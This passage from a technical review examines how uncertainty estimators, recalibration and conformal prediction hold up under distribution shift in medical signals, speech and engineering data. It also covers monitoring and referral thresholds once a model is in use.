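The best method depends on the task, the score and sometimes whether the network predicts systolic or diastolic pressure. Many differences between methods are small. For example, when predicting systolic pressure in new patients, the ResNet ensemble had a CRPS of 8.71 and a single network had 8.81. Bench and colleagues tested only one dropout rate, 5%, and note that tuning it might change the ranking.

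The task was much harder with new patients. The ResNet ensemble's systolic error rose from 8.6 to 12.3 mmHg, while predicting the training median for everyone would give an error of 14.9 mmHg. The network therefore improves little on the median for patients absent from its training data, and much of the interval's width comes from differences between people that the pulse signal does not capture.

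#### Recalibration with new patients

Good calibration on known patients did not predict good calibration on new ones. In a new calculation from the published systolic scores, Kendall's tau between the rankings of 15 versions by ENCE on known and new patients was −0.14 for ResNet and −0.12 for AlexNet. The versions are not independent, since many are recalibrated forms of the same model. These recalibrated versions are also the main reason for the result, because they tended to rank ahead of the others on known patients but behind them on new ones.

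The narrower intervals should contain 68% of the readings. With known patients, conformal prediction raised a single ResNet's systolic coverage from 66% to 68%. With new patients, it lowered coverage from 65% to 59%. Temperature scaling lowered the ensemble's coverage from the target of 68% to 63%.

Bench and colleagues suspect that the calibration and test patients differed too much, but they do not rule out an implementation problem or draw a firm conclusion about which method suits new patients. A difference between the patient groups is plausible because the 16,200 calibration recordings come from only 45 patients, with 360 from each. If a patient's errors resemble one another, these recordings provide far less information than 16,200 independent ones would, and the intervals will be too narrow if the calibration patients happen to be even slightly easier to predict.

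The two studies split the patients the same way and use the same type of ResNet, yet on the 144 test patients recalibration helped in one and reduced coverage in the other. Much of the difference comes from how well calibrated the ensembles were beforehand. The Gaussian ensemble of Moulaeifard and colleagues was overconfident, and recalibration improved its score by widening its intervals. The ensemble of Bench and colleagues already had the right coverage, and recalibration narrowed its intervals. Anyone who recalibrates on a few dozen people should first check whether the uncorrected intervals miss their target coverage by more than chance could explain in so small a group.

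#### A better average and fewer detected cases

For atrial fibrillation, isotonic regression reduced the ResNet ensemble's ECE from 0.074 to 0.050. After recalibration, the ensemble correctly labelled 46% of recordings with atrial fibrillation, down from 61%, and 95% of recordings without it, up from 88%. Recalibration had lowered the predicted probability for many borderline recordings to below one half. A clinic that screens for the condition would have to lower its decision threshold after recalibrating, or it would miss more patients.

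Bench and colleagues also measured calibration separately for recordings with and without atrial fibrillation. Isotonic regression made the ensemble worse on both groups, raising ECE from 0.013 to 0.182 without the condition and from 0.186 to 0.264 with it. Even a perfectly calibrated model would fail this test, though Bench and colleagues take the result as a warning about reliability in each class. If a model gives ten recordings an 80% probability of atrial fibrillation and eight have it, the model is calibrated, but at that 80% confidence its accuracy is 100% among the eight and zero among the other two. Users don't know the true label in advance, so a check on groups they can identify, such as age or device, would be more useful.

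In this task's test set, all 9,580 recordings without atrial fibrillation come from five people, so one unusual wearer could change the ranking of the estimators.

### Electrical signals from the heart and brain

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, usually through 12 channels, and one recording can show several disorders at once. In *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) compared five uncertainty estimators on the same network, using internal data, external data and recordings unlike any in training. Ensembles gave more robust uncertainty estimates than single networks or methods that sample from one network, such as dropout, but all the methods had difficulty quantifying uncertainty accurately under shift. Letting the model decline uncertain recordings made it easier to detect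 that the data had changed.

This result agrees with the ranking on images, and it comes from a natural change of data source. Such tests were rare in earlier ECG work. Barandas and colleagues list seven previous studies with uncertainty estimates, and the only one that used external validation did not measure calibration. One of the seven, a 2021 comparison by Vranken and colleagues, found that particular versions of variational inference and of ensembles ranked errors better and were better calibrated than the alternatives, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. An ensemble was therefore among the best methods in both comparisons, but variational inference did better in the 2021 comparison than its record on large image networks would suggest.

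Results on other body signals are similar. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift* (2021) tested dropout, ensembles and other estimators under several forms of shift. According to the review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023), the ensembles were more accurate than dropout and represented knowledge uncertainty better. The review also notes that ensembles can be impractical for devices that respond to brain signals, because these devices often need a model fitted to each user, and training several networks for every new user can take too long.

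An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The signal is noisy, so estimators give high uncertainty even for familiar people, which makes unfamiliar recordings harder to detect. *Uncertainty Quantification for cross-subject Motor Imagery classification* (2024) isolates the effect of a new person. Nine people imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, both feet or the tongue while 22 electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers tested dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and two other methods that add randomness at prediction time, both on people represented in the training data and on people left out. The equipment, instructions and four labels stayed the same, so any difference between the two tests comes from the people. With nine people, such a test can establish only large differences between estimators.

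When a model is applied to a different data collection, even its point predictions can be far off. In *Assessing the robustness of deep learning based brain age prediction models*, Tveitstøl, Tveter and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict a person's age from EEG and tested them on other collections. Depending on the pair of collections, the correlation between predicted and true age ranged from −0.11 to 0.84, and R², the share of variance the predictions explain, ranged from −704.89 to 0.65.

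An R² of −705 means that the mean squared error was 706 times the variance of the ages. This can happen when everyone in a collection is about the same age. If the ages have a standard deviation of one year, a constant error of 27 years is enough to produce a score this low. Correcting each model's offset with the average age in the new collection substantially improved some of the scores.

The correction used by Tveitstøl and colleagues is relevant to the blood-pressure results, although they did not compare uncertainty estimators. As Moulaeifard and colleagues applied them, temperature scaling, isotonic regression and conformal prediction change an interval's width but not its centre. Average pressures in three of the external collections were 13 to 19 mmHg higher than in the training data. If the networks underestimated these pressures by a roughly constant amount, a few reference readings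 from the new group would be enough to correct the centre, and narrower intervals could then reach the same coverage. This adjustment is the equivalent of a base-rate correction for a predicted quantity, and both require some knowledge of the new population.

### Speech and environmental sound

Audio researchers can create shifts as easily as image researchers can, by mixing noise into clean recordings:

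x(t) = s(t) + g · n(t)

Here s is the speech, n is a recording of noise and g is a factor that sets the noise's strength. That strength is usually measured by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of speech power to noise power. At 20 decibels the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. As with the CIFAR-10-C filters, the experimenter keeps the original labels and can increase the damage in steps.

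People speak louder and more slowly in noisy places, rooms add echoes, and phones often filter sound before storing it. Adding noise to clean speech does not reproduce these effects, so a model calibrated on such mixtures may be miscalibrated in a real café with the same signal-to-noise ratio. Real recordings contain all these effects but rarely come with a clean copy, so the exact strength of the disturbance is unknown. A compromise is to play recorded speech through a loudspeaker and re-record it with several microphones in different rooms. This changes the equipment and echoes while keeping the words and voices the same, but the people speaking still do not react to the noise.

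The evidence on speech bears only indirectly on how estimators rank. *Uncertainty-Based Ensemble Learning For Speech Classification* (2024) combined several pretrained speech models and used their uncertainty to decide how much each should contribute. Weighting the models by their uncertainty and applying a threshold to it both improved accuracy more than the alternatives. But the researchers had to search for the threshold by hand on each data set, which they consider impractical in real use. They measured the accuracy of the combined prediction, so a gain shows that the uncertainty was informative, but not that it was calibrated. The separate thresholds also suggest that a given uncertainty value may not mean the same thing in two speech collections.

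Emotion recognition also has uncertain labels, because listeners often disagree about what a speaker feels. *End-to-End Label Uncertainty Modeling in Speech Emotion Recognition using Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) trains a model to predict that disagreement. If half the listeners hear anger and half hear fear, a good estimator should give each emotion 50%, and more training data should not raise its confidence. Listeners in a new collection may give a different distribution of answers even for identical recordings. This is concept shift, and no estimator can detect it from the sound.

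Neither speech study shows whether an ensemble stays better calibrated than dropout on a new accent or microphone. The results on heart and pulse signals are a reason to expect an advantage for ensembles whose members start from different random weights. But many speech systems start from a shared pretrained model, and ensembles of language models fine-tuned that way gained little.

For recordings of birds or other environmental sound, a new site also brings label shift. If a species makes up 20% of the calls in one forest and 2% in another, an 80% confidence in that species in the first forest should fall to 25% in the second, even if the bird sounds exactly the same. A useful test on new sites would therefore report each estimator's results before and after adjusting for species frequency, and report sites with new recorders separately from sites with the same recorders.

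### Several changes in one test

An external test is realistic because many things change at once, but this also means it seldom shows what caused the result. *ADAPTOOD* (Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for adapting ECG models, gives the example of a model trained on young adults and applied to elderly patients recorded with a different device. If the model's intervals are too narrow, the cause could be either the patients' age or the device, and each may need a different remedy.

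The blood-pressure collections differ in patients, surroundings and length of recording, and perhaps in the quality of the reference readings. The training labels come from a catheter inside an artery. If an outside collection uses a cuff, or matches readings to pulse signals less exactly, part of the measured error comes from the labels. Suppose a network's errors have a standard deviation of 15.5 mmHg and its 95% intervals are exactly right. If the new reference readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the same intervals will contain only 92% of them. An estimator whose intervals are too wide would then look better calibrated, even though neither the network nor the patients' true pressures had changed.

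The number of people also limits the comparison. Moulaeifard and colleagues estimated statistical uncertainty by resampling recordings rather than people. BCG has about 77 recordings for each of its 40 participants, so the published confidence intervals for BCG are probably too narrow. UCI and Sensors both come from versions of the MIMIC intensive-care archive, so they are less independent than datasets from two separate hospitals would be.

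Controlled experiments could help explain some of these results. PPGBP's recordings last 2.1 seconds and contain two or three heartbeats, whereas the training recordings contain about a dozen. Cutting the familiar test recordings to 2.1 seconds would show whether length alone makes the squared-error ensemble's members disagree so strongly, since the patients, sensor and labels would stay the same. Researchers could isolate the device's effect by having the same people wear two sensors at once, with one arterial reading as the reference for both.

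## Choosing, recalibrating and monitoring an estimator in use

Published rankings of estimators vary too much between data sets for a hospital or company to adopt a top-ranked estimator without testing it. The organization can run a small comparison on its own records before launch and collect some new labels afterwards.

### Choosing on held-out sites, devices or periods

How an analyst splits the records can determine the result of a comparison. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 estimators on seven engineering tables, split in three ways. The first split was random. In the second, a mild shift, the test rows came disproportionately from one end of the range of an important variable, such as air temperature, but the training rows still covered the whole range. In the third,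 a severe shift, the training rows stopped at a cut-off and the test rows lay beyond it. For example, the test rows were concrete older than 28 days or the hottest quarter of a power plant's hours. For two tables, the severe shift was a new kind of jet-engine fault in one and an air-quality sensor's first winter in the other.

The table shows the average coverage of 95% intervals for seven of the estimators. Width is a fraction of the full range of the predicted quantity.

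| Estimator | Random split | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Gaussian process with conformal prediction | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees with a predicted spread | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
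| Random forest with predicted quantiles | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantiles with conformal prediction | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |

Anyone who saw only the random split would have expected nearly all of these to work. A statistical test found no consistent order among the estimators on any of the three splits, although with seven tables it could have detected only large differences. Dropout had slightly better coverage than the deep ensemble under both shifts, but this may be chance, and the deep ensemble usually does better on corrupted photographs.

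The estimators failed for different reasons, which are more useful than the average ranks for choosing between them. The tree-based methods again could not continue a trend beyond their training data. In a table of simulated buildings, the training designs had glazing of up to 25% and the test designs had 40%. At 40%, two of the tree-based methods predicted the heating load they had learned at 25%, which averaged 22.8 kWh/m², while the true average was 25.4. The intervals of all the tree-based methods contained the true value at most 4% of the time, with or without conformal prediction. Such intervals are therefore a poor choice if an important input will leave its training range.

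Gaussian processes reach higher coverage by giving very wide intervals. The deep ensemble's 95% intervals were too narrow and contained the true value only 60% of the time. They were wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, so they could still help staff decide which predictions to check.

A comparison before launch could go as follows:

1. Write down what will differ in use, such as the site, device, user group or year, and hold out whole units of that kind.
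2. Train a plain model, a recalibrated version of it and an ensemble of about five.
3. Take the recalibration data from units that the model has not trained on.
4. Score each candidate on the decision it will support.
5. Repeat the comparison with other units held out.
6. Report how uncertain the resulting order is.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Lawal and colleagues calibrated conformal prediction for jet engines twice, once on whole engines and once on random rows, where the model had already seen other rows from the same engines. Calibrating on random rows lowered the simplest version's coverage on new engines from 96% to 90% overall, and from 90% to 78% in the worst band of remaining engine life. It also made the intervals about a quarter narrower, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone who did not check coverage.

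For step 4, the score depends on the use:

| Use of the estimate | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Sending doubtful cases to a person | errors among the accepted cases, at a workload the staff can handle |
| Giving an interval | coverage and width, overall and for each site or group |
| Raising an alarm | false alarms on unchanged data, and the delay before a real change triggers one |

Judging which estimator is better takes several held-out units, such as sites or people. If two estimators were equally good, one would beat the other at five or more of six held-out sites 22% of the time, and at all six 3% of the time. Moulaeifard and colleagues compare models on pulse signals in a way that others could copy. They resample the test data many times, compute the difference between two models each time, and put every model that is not significantly worse than the best into a top tier. A user can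 then choose the model in that tier that needs the least compute. The resampling should draw whole people or sites, not single recordings.

An estimator still needs such a test after careful tuning on familiar data. Lawal and colleagues tuned each method on its training data and found that the gain on validation data had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the gain on the random split, 0.40 with the gain under the mild shift and 0.04 with the gain under the severe one. For the Gaussian process with conformal prediction, tuning cut coverage under the severe shift from 100% to 54% on a ship-engine table but raised it from 25% to 72% on the buildings.

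### What new labels can show

After launch, a team can check a random sample of predictions against the truth. If the true accuracy is p and the team labels n independent cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 3 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.95 points with 1,000. The measured accuracy will therefore usually lie between 84% and 96% with 100 labels, and between 88% and 92% with 1,000. If the model's average confidence is 95%, it is overconfident by 5 points, which 100 labels would often be too few to establish but 1,000 would leave in little doubt.

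Labels carry less information when several come from the same person. If each person contributes m recordings and the correctness of the predictions on any two of them has a correlation of r, then n recordings contain about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 20 people, 50 recordings each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 169 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points.

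Estimating expected calibration error takes more labels than estimating accuracy because the labels are divided into groups. With ten groups of ten cases, each about 90% accurate, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured error of about 0.07 by chance. With ten groups of 100, it would be about 0.024. A hundred labels are enough to adjust one number, such as a temperature or a constant offset, but not to fit a detailed recalibration curve.

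The team can also use a hundred new labels to set the threshold for ordinary conformal prediction. For a target of 90% coverage, the threshold is the 91st smallest score. If the labels are a random sample of the new cases, actual coverage will usually be between 84% and 95%. With 1,000 labels, the range narrows to 88–92%.

Retraining the whole model on so few labels is riskier. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes keeping the old model and training a small second model to predict when the old one is right. If the new labels contain random mistakes at a constant rate, for example, the second model may need to learn only a single number. A large model retrained on the same cases might fit the mistakes and become overconfident.

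*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares having only labels from the old population, adding unlimited unlabelled data from the new one, and also adding some new labels. A prediction set that lists every possible answer is always valid and needs no new labels, so labels matter for making sets that are both valid and short. When inputs and outcomes change together, a user who relies on the old labels has to either measure coverage on new ones or justify it with another assumption about the shift.

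### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction uses old labels and new unlabelled inputs. It gives more influence to old cases that resemble the new population. The weight of a case with inputs x is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how much more common such inputs are in the new population. The method then works like this:

1. Train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If it gives an input a probability c of being new, c/(1 − c) is an estimate of the weight, up to a constant that cancels out.
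2. Compute the usual conformal score for each held-out old case, such as the absolute error.
3. For a new case, add its own weight to the total weight of the held-out cases.
4. Go through the held-out cases from the smallest score upwards until their weights reach 90% of this total. The score at that point is the threshold.
5. If all the held-out cases together fall short of 90%, return an infinite interval. In practice, the method then gives no answer.

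Suppose there are 99 held-out cases, each with a weight of 1. A new case with a weight of 1 brings the total weight to 100, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A new case with a weight of 15 brings the total to 114. The held-out cases supply only 87% of that, less than the required 90%, so the interval is infinite. In this example, the interval is finite only if the new case has a weight of 11 or less.

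Tibshirani and colleagues proved the theorem behind the method in 2019, and *KMM-CP* (2026) restates it. Average coverage on the new population reaches the target if the relation between inputs and outcome has not changed, every kind of new input can also occur in the old data, and the weights are correct. The average is over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can still give too little coverage. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that a stricter target can make the guarantee hold with high probability for the user's own calibration set.

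#### Tests on graded and natural shifts

Large weights on a few cases leave little information for setting the threshold. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If 90 held-out cases have a weight of 0.1 and ten have a weight of 5, the 100 cases count as about 14 equally weighted cases. The table shows how the weighted method performed in tests by Lawal and colleagues with a target coverage of 95%. Coverage is calculated only over cases with a finite interval.

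| Data | ESS, mild shift | No answer, mild | Coverage, mild | No answer, severe | Coverage, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Heating of buildings | 12 | 54% | 94% | 100% | none answered |
| Power plant output | 172 | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht resistance | 7 | 76% | 90% | 100% | none answered |
| Ship engine wear | 130 | 0% | 94% | 100% | none answered |
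| Jet engine life | 203 | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |

Under the mild shift, weighting helped where the effective sample was large. On the six tables other than jet engines, it raised average coverage from 91% to 95% and coverage in the worst group from 83% to 92%. The researchers had created the shift, so they could also test the method with the exact weights. It left 28% of cases unanswered with those and 26% with estimated weights, so estimation error did not explain the unanswered cases.

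Under the severe shift, the method seldom gave an interval on the five tables whose main variable left its training range. This was appropriate, since nothing in the old data could justify one there. The few intervals it did give were not always reliable. Coverage on concrete was 67%, though that figure is based on about eight cases per run. A company that uses the method needs to decide in advance what happens to the cases without an interval.

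Air quality is the only one of these data sets that comes from a real deployment over time. A cheap sensor on an Italian street estimated carbon monoxide, and a reference instrument beside it measured the true level. In one run trained on data from before December, the deep ensemble's 95% intervals covered 77% to 84% of the readings in each month from December to March. Ordinary conformal prediction with boosted quantiles covered 86% to 93%. The weighted version covered 95%, but only in the third of the hours for which it gave an interval. No theorem guaranteed that coverage, because the relation between sensor and gas may have changed in winter.

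*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) also used CIFAR-10.1, the newer photographs on which conformal prediction had already fallen short of its target. The user fixes the number of labels in a set, and the method estimates how often the set will miss the true label. The true miss rate at least doubled on the newer photographs, and without weights, the tighter of the method's two estimates reflected none of this increase. Weights based on the model's output scores gave more accurate estimates than weights based on its internal features, but the tighter estimate was still too low with three of the four classifiers used to compute the weights.

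*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) found that limiting the largest weights made coverage vary much less between trials on artificial data. A very low limit slightly reduced average coverage.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

Weighting cannot correct a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. If the true outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, a user can correct the intervals as they come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose this update:

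αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate used to set the current interval, and errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it did not. The step size γ controls how quickly αₜ adjusts. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises αₜ by 0.0005. These changes balance when one interval in ten misses.

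If a shift doubles the miss rate at every setting, the correct αₜ falls from 0.10 to 0.05. On average, the update closes half of this gap after about 70 outcomes and nine tenths after about 230. A larger step closes it faster but makes the intervals fluctuate more.

The method makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T outcomes, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

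(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With a starting rate of 0.10 and a step of 0.005, the guarantee allows average coverage to deviate from its target by up to 181/T after T outcomes. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 after 10,000. The guarantee concerns only the average over time, and a forecaster who gives an infinite interval on nine days and an empty one on the tenth also has 90% coverage.

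Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, refitting the forecasting model each day on about five years of prices. They show four stocks where fixed conformal intervals clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% on all 12. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds short-term performance without requiring the user to know the size of the shift or keep the model fixed.

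Stock prices suit this method because the true value is known the next day. A lender may wait a year to learn whether a customer repays, and the intervals will be wrong in the meantime. Lawal and colleagues suggest using the air-quality data to test how few labels adaptive methods need after a change of season.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes several tools that estimate a model's accuracy from its outputs on new, unlabelled cases. The simplest takes the model's average confidence as its accuracy. A refinement takes the model's accuracy in each confidence band on old labelled data and averages these accuracies, weighted by how many new cases fall into each band.

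Suppose a model is 95% accurate on confident cases and 70% accurate on doubtful ones, and that 70% of the old cases were confident. The table shows the refined method's estimates after different changes.

| Change | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Half of the cases are now doubtful | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Half are doubtful, and accuracy falls to 90% and 60% in the two bands | 82.5% | 75.0% |
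| Same inputs, but a new labelling rule lowers accuracy to 80% | 87.5% | 80.0% |

The method assumes that a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy as before. This holds in the second row but not in the last two. The method can therefore detect a drop in a model's confidence, but not that the model has become overconfident, which is a common failure under shift.

Other methods make different assumptions. Confidence optimal transport (COT), for example, assumes that label frequencies have not changed. It estimates error as the distance between the model's confidences on the new cases and the old label frequencies. If 10% of patients used to be ill and the model now confidently flags 20%, COT counts the extra 10% of patients as errors, even if they are all ill.

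Disagreement between models can similarly estimate the error rate. Two copies of a network, trained from different random starts, label the new cases, and the share on which they differ is the estimate. This works only if the copies make sufficiently different mistakes. For example, two language models fine-tuned from the same base might disagree on 3% of cases while both are wrong on 20%.

*ODD* (2025) builds on a more cautious method, which, like the CALD alarm for tabular foundation models, trains a model to contradict the original predictions on new data. The more predictions the model can contradict, the lower the accuracy estimate. *ODD* refines this by measuring how much the old and new data overlap. It also reports how often an estimate is no higher than the true accuracy, which is useful to anyone who would prefer a false alarm to a missed failure.

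Accuracy alone can also be the wrong quantity to monitor. In the earlier example of label shift, a model's accuracy stayed at 80% although fewer than a third of the patients it called ill were ill. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that calibrates each label separately and also estimates scores such as F1. The paper reports the best results to date on photographs and medical images from different sources. Under pure label shift, however, a calibration learned in the old hospital would still estimate that 80% of the flagged patients are ill.

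In the air-quality sensor data, no input had more than 1.6% of its winter values outside the earlier range, so an alarm for unusual values would have had little to detect. Combinations of values did change, and the effective sample size of the weighted method fell from 579 on familiar data to 33. An operator without labels would have known from this drop that something was different, but not that the intervals of most methods had become too narrow.

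Label-free estimates are therefore best used to decide when to collect labels. In Lawal and colleagues' study, estimators lost the most coverage where their prediction errors had grown most (rank correlation 0.74), so even a few labels are informative. A team that labels 50 random cases a week has 200 after a month, enough that a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would be nearly five standard errors.

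### Referral thresholds

A common way to use an estimator is to accept confident predictions and send the rest to a person. Suppose a laboratory handles 1,000 cases a day and refers those with a confidence below 0.85. It chose this threshold because it gave an error rate of 5% among accepted cases. The data then shift, which lowers the model's confidence and also makes it less accurate at a given confidence.

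| Confidence | Cases before | Wrong before | Cases after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 400 | 16 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 300 | 30 | 300 | 48 |
| Below 0.85, referred | 200 | 60 | 300 | 120 |

Before the shift, 40 of the 800 accepted predictions were wrong (5%). After it, 64 of 700 were wrong (9.1%), even though staff reviewed 300 cases instead of 200.

If the laboratory raised the threshold to 0.95, the error rate among accepted cases would fall to 4%, but the staff would have to review 600 cases a day, three times the original number. If they can review only 200 cases a day and choose them at random from the lowest band, 104 of the 800 accepted predictions will be wrong, or 13%. No threshold on this estimator restores both the old error rate and the old workload. Restoring both would require a more accurate model or an estimator that is better at finding errors.

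When referrals rise, staff at least know that something may be wrong. If another laboratory defines the disease differently, so that the labels change but the inputs don't, there will still be 200 referrals a day, and errors among the 800 accepted cases could double to 80 without any visible sign.

To monitor the model, the laboratory should check a random sample of accepted cases as well as the referred cases that staff already check, because labels from referred cases contain no information about errors among the accepted ones. A sample of 100 accepted cases is not quite enough to distinguish an error rate of 9.1% from 5%, but a sample of 1,000 clearly is. At 25 checks a day, checking 1,000 cases takes 40 days.

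### The cost of an ensemble

Whether an ensemble is worth its extra computation depends on the decision it supports. Suppose that in the laboratory above, an ensemble of five keeps the error rate at 5% with 180 referrals per 1,000 cases instead of 200, and that each review costs $5. The ensemble saves $100 per 1,000 cases, or 10 cents per case. Ignoring training costs, it saves money overall if each of the four additional networks costs less than 2.5 cents per case to run.

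A small network for tables or sensor signals costs far less than that, but a large language model may not. The laboratory should measure the saving on held-out sites. It should also include a recalibrated single network in the comparison, because on pulse signals this sometimes gave better intervals than an uncorrected ensemble.

### Guidance for pulse signals

*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) advises manufacturers and clinicians who use pulse signals. It comes from a European project whose partners include the national measurement institutes of Germany, Britain and France. The advice is not legally binding, and the project's results are not intended to inform clinical decisions directly.

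Suppose a clinician treats a patient if a measured quantity exceeds a limit. If the whole 95% interval lies above the limit, the clinician can treat with confidence. If the interval includes the limit, it may be better to measure again. If the stated 95% interval had a true coverage of only 80%, the clinician would be too sure of the decision.

Harris and colleagues recommend first choosing a method that gives the kind of estimate the user needs, such as an interval or a probability. The developer then tests several versions of the model, checks calibration both overall and on subsets of the data, and picks the best compromise between calibration and accuracy. They generally prefer methods that account for both noise in the data and uncertainty about the model itself.

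A diagnosis based on one recording needs an accurate uncertainty estimate for that recording. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that good numerical measures of this accuracy are lacking. They suggest checking the estimates over groups of recordings instead, such as those with similar signal quality or the same diagnosis.

For a well-calibrated model, the expected normalised calibration error grows with the square root of the number of groups, so going from 10 groups to 40 would roughly double it. Two published values are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same grouping. Harris and colleagues leave the choice of a threshold for keeping or discarding an estimate to future work.

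### Synthetic tests as a first check

Artificial changes remain useful because they take almost no effort. A developer can alter held-out records and often keep their labels, as with Salvador and colleagues' pixelated photographs. In a table, the developer could enter a laboratory value in the wrong unit or push one input beyond its training range. In sensor data, they could silence a channel or shorten the recording.

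A usable estimator should become less certain when altering the records makes its predictions worse. The intensive-care networks that grew more certain after one input was multiplied by 1,000 would have failed this check within minutes. Tree-based intervals that stay equally narrow however far an input moves beyond its range would also have failed. The developer can use the same altered records to test whether alarms reach the staff and whether unanswered cases go to someone who can deal with them.

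These tests are good for rejecting estimators but are poor evidence for choosing among those that pass. To choose, the developer needs records from sites, devices or periods the model has not seen.
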